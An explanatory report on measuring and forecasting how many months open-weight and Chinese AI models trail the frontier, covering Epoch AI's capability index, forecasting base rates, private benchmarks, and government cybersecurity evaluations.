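# How often AI developers catch up to the frontier: past records, commoditisation predictions and how to forecast the next case

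## What counts as catching up, and what is a base rate?

AI developers compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, which are programs that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have led since 2023. Other developers, many of them Chinese, have usually matched the leaders' models some months later. The length of this delay matters well beyond the industry. If a new model is good at breaking into computer networks, the delay is all the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model of similar skill. This concern motivated *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

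Each impressive release from a trailing developer also revives the prediction that AI models will become a commodity, like wheat, which buyers choose on price alone. Forecasting websites have collected probabilities for many events of this kind and recorded how they turned out. Forecasters can use these records to see how often developers have caught up before, and start from that frequency when judging the next case. This is difficult because people use "caught up" for several different events.

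### Models, scores and followers

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is available only through its developer's own service. Journalists and forecasters often write "open source" when they mean open-weight, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. It uses "open-source" for models that also come with such things as their code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use them for any purpose, though it notes continuing disagreement over which of these parts are essential.

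A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a benchmark that tests visual reasoning with 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. Models' scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. No single benchmark covers everything a model can do, so Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As of May 2026, the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 126 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.

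The frontier is the highest capability score that any publicly known model has reached by a given date, so it cannot fall. Bengio and colleagues use "frontier AI" more loosely, for any particularly capable general-purpose AI, and in that sense several companies can be at the frontier together.

A follower is a developer, or a group of developers, whose best model scores below the frontier. A group can be defined by country or by whether its models are open. In July 2026 Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, gave the same estimate, three to five months, for the gap between open and closed models and the gap between Chinese and American ones. One estimate can cover both gaps while the best open-weight model is also the best Chinese one. But the two groupings can differ, since OpenAI has released an American open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba keeps its Qwen3-Max closed. Meta's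 Muse Spark is American and closed, so it belongs to neither trailing group, but Meta was still a follower when it released the model in April 2026, because Epoch AI scores Muse Spark at 155 points and OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 21 trillion trillion FLOP for GPT-4 and 5.8 trillion trillion for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI with just over a quarter of the compute, so a follower can pass an old frontier model without matching its training compute.

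### Three events under one name

Moonshot AI launched its new flagship model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by claiming that America's commanding lead was gone, that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the American frontier only weeks before, and that K3 cost substantially less. Each of these claims could be true even if the other two were false.

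The level of models from a few weeks ago is a fixed target, because nothing the leader does next can raise it. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a question of this type, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), on whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. It resolved Yes. If followers keep improving at a roughly steady rate, they will eventually pass any fixed target, and the only real uncertainty is when.

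Taking the lead is a moving target, because it depends on where the leader stands at a future date. The betting market Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* pays out on whichever company holds first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Followers could match every frontier model within a year and still never hold first place, so a long run of successes on fixed targets is weak evidence about moving ones.

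First place also depends on the yardstick. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites), as Axios reported. On the broader index of the evaluator Artificial Analysis it came third, behind both, according to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A market for AI models is commoditised when buyers treat rival models as interchangeable and the price falls towards the cost of running them. Equal capability does not guarantee this. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, performed about as well as Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 on short cybersecurity tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, roughly 45 times as much. Opus 4.5's price could not last if buyers saw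 the two as the same product. These are list prices in one narrow field, so they don't show what most customers do.

Falling prices alone would not prove commoditisation either. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reduce the cost of the GPT-4 API by at least* (2023) was a question on whether OpenAI would cut the price other companies paid to use GPT-4 in their software by at least two thirds before 2024. It resolved Yes in November 2023. A seller may cut its price because rivals have caught up or because its own running costs have dropped.

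### Backward lag and catch-up time

Suppose a leader releases a model that scores 100 on 1 January and another that scores 110 on 1 July. A follower releases a model that scores 100 on 1 September. How far behind is the follower?

Suppose that on 1 January a leader releases a model that scores 100, on 1 July it releases a better one, and on 1 September a follower first scores 100. Backward lag is how long ago the frontier was at the level of the follower's best model. On 1 September it is two months, because the frontier stayed at 100 until 1 July. Catch-up time runs from the release of a frontier model until a follower first matches its score, which for the January model is eight months. The six-month difference is the time the leader spent at 100, so it grows when a leader waits longer between releases.

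The two measures also change differently over time. If neither company releases another model before 1 December, the backward lag grows to five months, while the January model's catch-up time remains fixed at eight months. The July model has no catch-up time yet.

Published figures include both kinds of lag. Epoch AI used a backward lag in October 2026, when it reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored on cybersecurity at the level the closed frontier had been at six to seven months earlier. AISI counts from release to release. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, and reported a four-month gap. For the invented leader and follower above, Epoch AI's method gives two months and AISI's gives eight.

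Other writers make a similar distinction under other names. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), a paper on agreements to pause AI development, separates "calendar lag" from "catch-up time". Gan's calendar lag is the backward lag. His catch-up time starts from a different moment, when the leader halts, and is the number of months the leader could stay halted and still remain ahead. In his example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to draw level with a halted leader, because it has less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the distinction but are not measurements.

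scaling01 speaks of a backward-looking and a forward-looking gap, and in July 2026 estimated both. Looking backward, K3 stood 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on a preliminary ECI score. Looking forward, trend lines implied that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview some 8.6 to 11 months after its launch in April 2026. Anyone who mistook the lag for the catch-up time would have expected a match by mid-September 2026, when the projections pointed to a date between late December and the following March. The projections are shaky in their own right, since scaling01 had to convert Mythos Preview's score from a scale that Anthropic uses internally. AISI attaches a related warning to its own lags: they do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April.

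### Base rates and scores for forecasts

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. If followers had matched eight of the last ten frontier models within a year, the base rate would be 80%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else would give followers about an 80% chance of matching the next one within a year.

The set of past cases is the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. If open-weight developers had matched only five of those same ten models within a year, their base rate would be 50%. Reference classes can also be tiny. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) is a moving-target question that covers several years in turn. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the part about 2026. One Yes in two cases gives a base rate of 50%, but with so few cases that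 is hardly better than having no base rate.

A case is censored if the event had not happened when observation stopped, so that only a minimum duration is known. Suppose followers matched one frontier model after 4 months and another after 6, and a third is still unmatched after 12. Leaving out the third gives an average of 5 months, and counting it as matched at 12 months gives 7.3, but both averages are too short. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, makes the same point about patients who have not had the event of interest when a study ends.

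Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide how a forecasting question is settled. Polymarket's criteria break a final tie by alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI on equal scores. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* was less specific. It required wins on "at least X" benchmarks, and its author left the number to be set later. Traders also argued over whether Meta's Llama 3.1 counted as open source, since Meta had published its weights but perhaps not all of its code. The market ended as N/A, with no answer.

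Even a careful rule can meet a case its author did not foresee, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to consider such cases. For example, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI opened K3 to users on 16 July but promised the weights only for 27 July. If a question about open-weight models had a deadline between those dates, its answer would depend on whether the rule meant the date the model opened to users or the date its weights were released.

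Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten should occur. A forecaster who gives every case the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without ever distinguishing likely cases from unlikely ones.

The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Metaculus forecasters gave the GPT-4 price cut a 43% chance, and it happened, so they scored (1 − 0.43)², or 0.32. They did worse on the frontier open-source model. Near the end of 2024, the forecast in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* was 15% for 1 January 2025. The question resolved Yes, for a score of (1 − 0.15)², or 0.72. One bad score is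 weak evidence of bad judgement, because an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven, so fair comparisons between forecasters use averages over many questions.

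## How is the lag behind the frontier measured?

A backward lag depends on the score used to compare models from different years, and on the rule for when a follower's model counts as equal to an older frontier model. Both can change the result a great deal. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, was 2.2 months behind on one index and 8.5 months behind on another.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a limited period. Early models score near 0% and later ones near 100%, and the benchmark hardly distinguishes between models at either end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks using a statistical framework called item response theory. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the framework comes from educational testing, where it lets people compare students who took different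 exams.

The ECI gives each model a single number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how quickly scores on it climb as models improve. Epoch AI likens a model's capability to a chess player's Elo rating, and a benchmark's difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle. The paper starts from the simple idea that a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard (0%) or far too easy (100%). Rounding off the two corners gives an S-shaped curve:

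score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and models with capabilities of 155, 160 and 165 score 73%, 88% and 95%. Raising capability from 150 to 155 adds 23 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 160 to 165 adds only 7. With a steeper slope, the same rise in scores would happen over a narrower range of capabilities.

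Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that come closest to reproducing its table of benchmark results. The table has many gaps because few people run old models on new tests. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark show how much harder the newer one is, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

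The fit determines only the differences between these numbers. If Epoch AI added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores would stay the same. Epoch AI therefore chose two fixed points, which its *FAQ* gives as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A gap of 8 points is thus two fifths of the distance between a leading model of June 2024 and one of August 2025, not 8% more correct answers.

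Every new result changes the fit, so earlier scores change too. Between May and September 2026, Kimi K2.6's score in Epoch AI's data fell from 151.60 to 151.00, while GPT-5.5 Pro's rose from 159.35 to 161.71.

A lag on the ECI is also an average over skills, so it can hide that a follower is level in one skill and well behind in another. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the single capability with four, partly because one ranking of difficulty can't account for benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

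### From scores to months

For its estimate of May 2026, Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May and repeated three steps:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far.
2. Find the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it.
3. Count the days since that date.

The average over all the days is the published lag.

Kimi K2.6 can serve as a worked example, at first without the word "significantly". Moonshot AI released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60 points, more than any earlier open-weight model. GPT-5 had brought the frontier to 150.00 in August 2025. GPT-5 Pro raised it to 150.21 on 7 October, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro then raised it to 153.45 on 18 November. The frontier therefore passed K2.6's score on 18 November, 153 days before K2.6 came out, so the lag on release day was about five months.

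The September scores also give a lag of 153 days. This could be an underestimate, because two closed systems from the summer of 2025, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, have no ECI score. If either would have scored above 151.60, K2.6 was more than eight months behind.

### When do two models count as level?

The calculation for K2.6 used a strict rule that counts a follower as level only if its score is at least as high. Under this rule, a tiny difference in score can change the measured lag by months. On 7 April 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.1 became the best Chinese model with 149.94 points, 0.06 short of GPT-5, so the strict lag of Chinese models stayed at 8.0 months. By September Epoch AI had re-estimated GLM-5.1 at 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. With that score, the lag on 7 April would have been 4.6 months.

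In May 2026, Epoch AI used the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating uncertainty, to judge how sure one can be that the older model is better than the follower. Epoch AI draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all. It then refits the whole index to that set and compares the two models, repeating the process many times. The follower counts as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. With 500 refits, 25 wins would be enough, even if the older model won the other 475.

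Comparing models within the same refit matters because much of the uncertainty affects all models together. In the May data, even GPT-5, which defines the 150 mark, has an interval from 146 to 158. An error that raises all the scores together does not change which model is ahead.

If K2.6 tied with Gemini 3 Pro, its lag on release day would fall from 5.0 to 4.3 months, because the lag would then be measured from the release of the next better model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on 11 December. If K2.6 also tied with GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag would be 2.4 months.

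The 5% rule favours the follower, especially when evidence is scarce. For example, Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 in the September data, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. About one refit in twenty therefore puts it at 157.8 or higher, well above GPT-5, which held the frontier when Qwen3-Max came out. Under the 5% rule, Qwen3-Max would have had no lag, even though it scored six points lower than GPT-5. More test results would probably have narrowed the interval and made the lag longer without any change in the model.

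A simpler rule treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It gives no advantage to a model with little evidence behind its score, but it ignores that some of Epoch AI's scores are much more certain than others. K2.6 is still five months behind, because Gemini 3 Pro scores 1.85 points higher.

### Why the lag rises and falls like a saw

The backward lag grows by one day every day until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. On a chart it looks like the teeth of a saw. Applying the strict rule to the scores of May 2026 gives three teeth:

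| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model (ECI) | First model above that score | Lag at start and end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3, 16 April 2025 | 8.5 to 9.4 months |
| 27 January–19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 to 8.4 months |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 to 6.3 months |

A measurement on 26 January would have shown a lag of more than nine months, and one made a day later would have shown less than six. The lag is at its lowest just after an impressive release, which is also when journalists are most likely to ask for an estimate.

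A leader's release can widen the gap in points, but it has no immediate effect on the backward lag if the follower is already behind. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April, K2.6's gap to the frontier jumped from 6.1 to 7.8 points, while its lag kept growing by one day per day.

The lags used for the table average seven months over the 148 days. Epoch AI reports six months for its own strict version, and its description of the method does not explain the difference. The same scores do reproduce Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points.

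### Epoch AI's published estimates

Epoch AI has published several lags based on the ECI, and they differ in more than their dates.

| Followers | Window | Counts as level if | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023–October 2025 | the difference is not statistically significant | 3.5 months |
| Open-weight models | January–May 2026 | ahead in at least 5% of refits | 4 months |
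| Open-weight models | January–May 2026 | the score itself is higher | 6 months |
| Chinese models | 2023–December 2025 | within one point | 7 months |

Epoch AI rounded the October 2025 figure to three months in its headline and gave a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14), and for early 2026 the gap was 8 points (interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI described the newer gap as slightly larger, but the two estimates hardly support a trend, because the older one's interval includes four months and the two use different kinds of average.

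The May 2026 estimate averages backward lags over days. For the October estimate, Epoch AI plotted the frontier and the best open-weight model against time, measured the horizontal distance between the two lines at each score, and averaged these distances, which are catch-up times. For example, the October method counts DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with 125 points against GPT-4's 126.

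The October method uses only scores that a follower has already reached. This leaves out the censored cases, where no follower has caught up yet, so the method underestimates the average lag.

Missing test results had the opposite effect. They mostly affect newer models, so the latest part of any lag chart is the most likely to change. In October 2025 the best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, at 139.6, about ten points below GPT-5. Epoch AI noted that the gap probably looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models did not have enough results yet. A later score confirmed this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had been available since July but had not yet been scored. It had a score of 145.8 in the May 2026 data, which reduced the gap to GPT-5 to about four points.

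Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. This was longer than the lag it found for open-weight models. The 14-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI leaves out the first model from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because both were probably below the true frontier. When it made the estimate, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026.

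The estimated lag is three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference is real. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an American open-weight model from July 2024, was statistically level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. This shortens the average lag for open-weight models but not for Chinese ones. The rest of the difference may come from the method, because the estimate for Chinese models averages over days and counts models as tied only if they are within one point of each other. The difference between the two estimates is therefore a poor measure of how far Chinese developers trail other open-weight developers.

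Epoch AI also says its estimates of the open-weight lag may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and companies hold back some closed models. The next section examines both reasons.

### The same calculation on another index

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated lags from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, using data from 17 June 2026. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 had beaten every open-weight model before them. For each of these, yaroslavvb counted the time from the first closed model with the same or a higher index to the open-weight model's release.

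This method gives the same result as the strict rule on release day, unless two scores are exactly equal. It makes no allowance for statistical ties. It also measures the lag only at its low points, so an average of these lags would be shorter than an average over all days. The lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

The choice of index matters more than any of this. The table compares three of yaroslavvb's lags with strict release-day lags for the same models, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. Each lag is counted from the release of the closed model in brackets.

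| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on Artificial Analysis' index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 9.8 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 3.4 months (o1-mini) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.5 months (GPT-5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Between DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2, the lag fell by about two thirds on one index and doubled on the other. V4-Pro set yaroslavvb's record for the smallest gap, but on the ECI it did not beat K2.6, released four days earlier. V4-Pro scored within a point of GPT-5, but it is still 6.5 months behind if differences of up to one point count as ties.

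yaroslavvb gives a reason to distrust the older lags. The index applies today's hard benchmarks to models of every date, so early models all score low and their order is noisy. It ranked one small model from early 2024, Solar Mini, above clearly stronger ones, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand. That may explain part of the 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3. It cannot explain the disagreement over the 2026 models, which score far above the floor. There the likelier cause is that the two indexes use different benchmarks and combine them differently. A claim that open-weight models are closing the gap, or falling behind, needs to name its index.

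### Trend lines instead of steps

The frontier moves in steps, so a lag depends on the exact dates of a few releases. A fitted trend line smooths out the steps. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that had set a new high since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for a separate line through ten earlier or non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

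A follower's lag is the time between the date the trend line reached the follower's score and the follower's release. The line reached K2.6's score of 151.00 points at the end of August 2025, 7.6 months before K2.6's release, whereas the lag measured using the steps is 5.0 months. The trend lag is longer because the line keeps rising between frontier releases, while the actual frontier stays flat. On 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the frontier was still at 150.3 and the line was at 154.0. It would be fairer to fit a second line to the follower's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the two lines.

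The slope also converts points into months. At 14 points a year, the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 equals 6.9 months, close to the lag under the strict rule. At the earlier pace of 6 points a year, the same gap would equal 16 months. The lag in months therefore shrinks when the leader speeds up, even if the gap in points stays the same.

Trend lines have their own uncertainty, because someone must decide where one trend ends and the next begins, and progress may not follow a straight line. For late April 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new frontier model ran from 157 to 165 points, a range equal to more than six months of progress. Trend lines are therefore better for describing the usual gap between two groups than for measuring the lag of a single model.

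### Estimates since May 2026

By the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate of open-weight models' lag on the general ECI. Its later estimates, such as the October one for cybersecurity, cover narrower skills. In September, it put open-weight models about seven months behind on its furniture test.

Kimi K3's general score in September 2026 was 157.33, a level the frontier had passed on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. On the strict rule, K3 was therefore 4.4 months behind when Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July, at the lower end of the range scaling01 had estimated from preliminary scores. The trend line gives 5.1 months. No Chinese model had beaten K3 by 1 September, when Epoch AI took its data, so by then the strict lag of Chinese models had grown to 5.9 months.

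## Do the published lags understate the gap?

Followers' weaker results on private benchmarks and leaders' unreleased models both suggest that the published lags are too short, including the four-month average for open-weight models that Edwards and Emberson (2026) reported in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The two-month lag on Artificial Analysis' index looks far too short as a measure of general capability. But the ECI's lags under the strict rule need less correction, because they are close to those of a US government testing centre that used some hidden tests.

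### Private and public tests

Anyone can read the questions of a public benchmark, so developers can train on them. They may do so by accident, when the questions appear in text collected from the web. Even a developer that removes the questions from its training data can still train on very similar tasks. Either way, the score rises faster than the underlying ability. Private benchmarks make this harder because their operators don't publish the questions.

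In 2026 a group of analysts compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. On most benchmarks, they set a threshold at every 5% of the score. They then measured how long after the first closed model crossed a threshold the first open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of these counted as a gap of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements gave a current gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

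The private figure is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's four months. Each measurement is a catch-up time, and a strong new follower can close several old gaps at once, including some longer than its own lag. Kimi K2.5 added a gap of about ten months on one private benchmark, although it was less than ten months behind. The difference between private and public benchmarks is more informative because the analysts treated both the same way.

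Developers of open-weight models are suspected of filtering test questions out of their training data carelessly, or of training with the tests in mind, which would raise their models' scores on public benchmarks. But the private benchmarks also contain different kinds of task from the public ones. The gap was longest in reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Open-weight models may have done badly on them because the questions were hidden or because the models are weaker at reasoning, and these data can't separate the two explanations. A better experiment would pair each public benchmark with a new, hidden set of questions of the same type and difficulty.

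Some flaws in the data probably make the gap on private benchmarks look too long. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and ARC-AGI's private questions have passed through closed developers' services during testing. To stop questions from leaking, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which run the models slightly worse than the developer would. Closed models are also tested more often, which gives them more chances to cross a threshold by luck.

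The analysts let Claude Opus 4.7 make many of the decisions about which measurements to accept, and overruled it only to accept ones it had rejected. Even so, the two sets of benchmarks have no questions in common, and both show that the gap was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

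CAISI's method is similar to the ECI's but has no slopes, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

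Most of V4-Pro's deficit comes from three of the nine benchmarks. On the other six, V4-Pro was never more than five percentage points below Opus 4.6, and on some it was ahead. The three exceptions were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
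| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI gives each field equal weight. The hacking challenges and the puzzles were each the only test in their field, so each counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. Different weights could have made the lag noticeably shorter. CAISI also estimated V4-Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges.

CAISI's choice has a good defence. All the models in the comparison scored at least 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests are little help in judging who is ahead. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which matters because it is an American agency comparing American companies with their Chinese rivals. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

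Hidden questions can't be the whole explanation for V4-Pro's poor results, because the hacking benchmark is public. DeepSeek's report did not include any of the three benchmarks. Developers choose which results to publish, and that choice alone can make a model look closer to the frontier, even if the model wasn't trained on any test questions.

V4-Pro's eight-month lag may also overstate how far behind open-weight models are as a group, because V4-Pro was not the best open-weight model of its month. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 scored higher and was only five months behind. CAISI did call V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model, but only among those it had evaluated so far.

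CAISI's next estimate of the lag was shorter, at six months instead of eight. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. But the new benchmark set left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4-Pro's weakest benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4-Pro. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the change of tests. Small choices in testing also affect the results, as mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

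CAISI's lags for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are slightly shorter than the strict ECI lags (8.5 and 6.9 months), so they give no reason to lengthen the strict ECI lags. But they are much longer than the lags on Artificial Analysis' index (2.2 and 3.4 months), which suggests that this index, and any average that counts statistical ties in the follower's favour, makes followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

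### Cybersecurity and furniture

Tests of a single skill give lags of similar length. Lee and Barry found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, 2026).

Epoch AI's furniture test, which has put open-weight models about seven months behind, is useful because it is so unlike the usual benchmarks that few developers are likely to have trained for it. It grew out of an exercise in which Epoch AI employees labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave AI models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part was first needed. However, the finished test is so small that results on a few photographs could change the order of two models.

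The main evidence that followers are getting closer comes from the UK's AISI. It found that the leading open-weight models of 2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours.

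| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | simulated network | none (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | at least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

V4-Pro's result on the simulated network suggests a lag longer than AISI's range of four to seven months. The model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall on them because it loses track of a long plan, even though it has the necessary hacking skills.

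AISI hasn't published the 2025 tests in the same detail, and the new range rests on two models. AISI made no special effort to maximise their performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in separate cybersecurity tests, which supports the lower end of the range. AISI says its findings apply only to cybersecurity.

Other publications report short gaps for AI models in general. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a gap of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and described it as narrower than it had been two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its four-month figure to a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models effectively closed. That is hard to reconcile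 with CAISI's results from the same spring, in which GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and V4-Pro scored 44%.

It is therefore unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The analysts who used 17 benchmarks found that it had grown since January 2025, AISI found that it was shrinking in cybersecurity, and CAISI's two estimates are hard to compare. But most of the estimates put followers between four and nine months behind in 2026.

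### Models that only the developer can use

Every lag so far starts from the date a leader announced or released a model, but the leader had the model earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 points out, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Even then, only selected organisations could use it. The public got a model of about the same strength, Fable 5, on 9 June.

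Suppose a follower reached this level on 9 December 2026. The catch-up time would be 6.0 months counted from Fable 5, 8.1 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview and 9.5 months from the day Anthropic's staff got access. The last figure is uncertain because the staff may have had an earlier version of the model in February.

Followers keep finished models to themselves for a while too. To compare what the companies have internally, one must therefore correct for both delays:

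internal lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower releases a matching model five months after the leader. If the leader waited six weeks before its release and the follower waited two weeks, the internal lag is about six months. Adding the leader's full delay would overstate the lag, because the follower also waited. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month. Nobody outside the companies knows the delays for most models, so this correction is little more than a guess.

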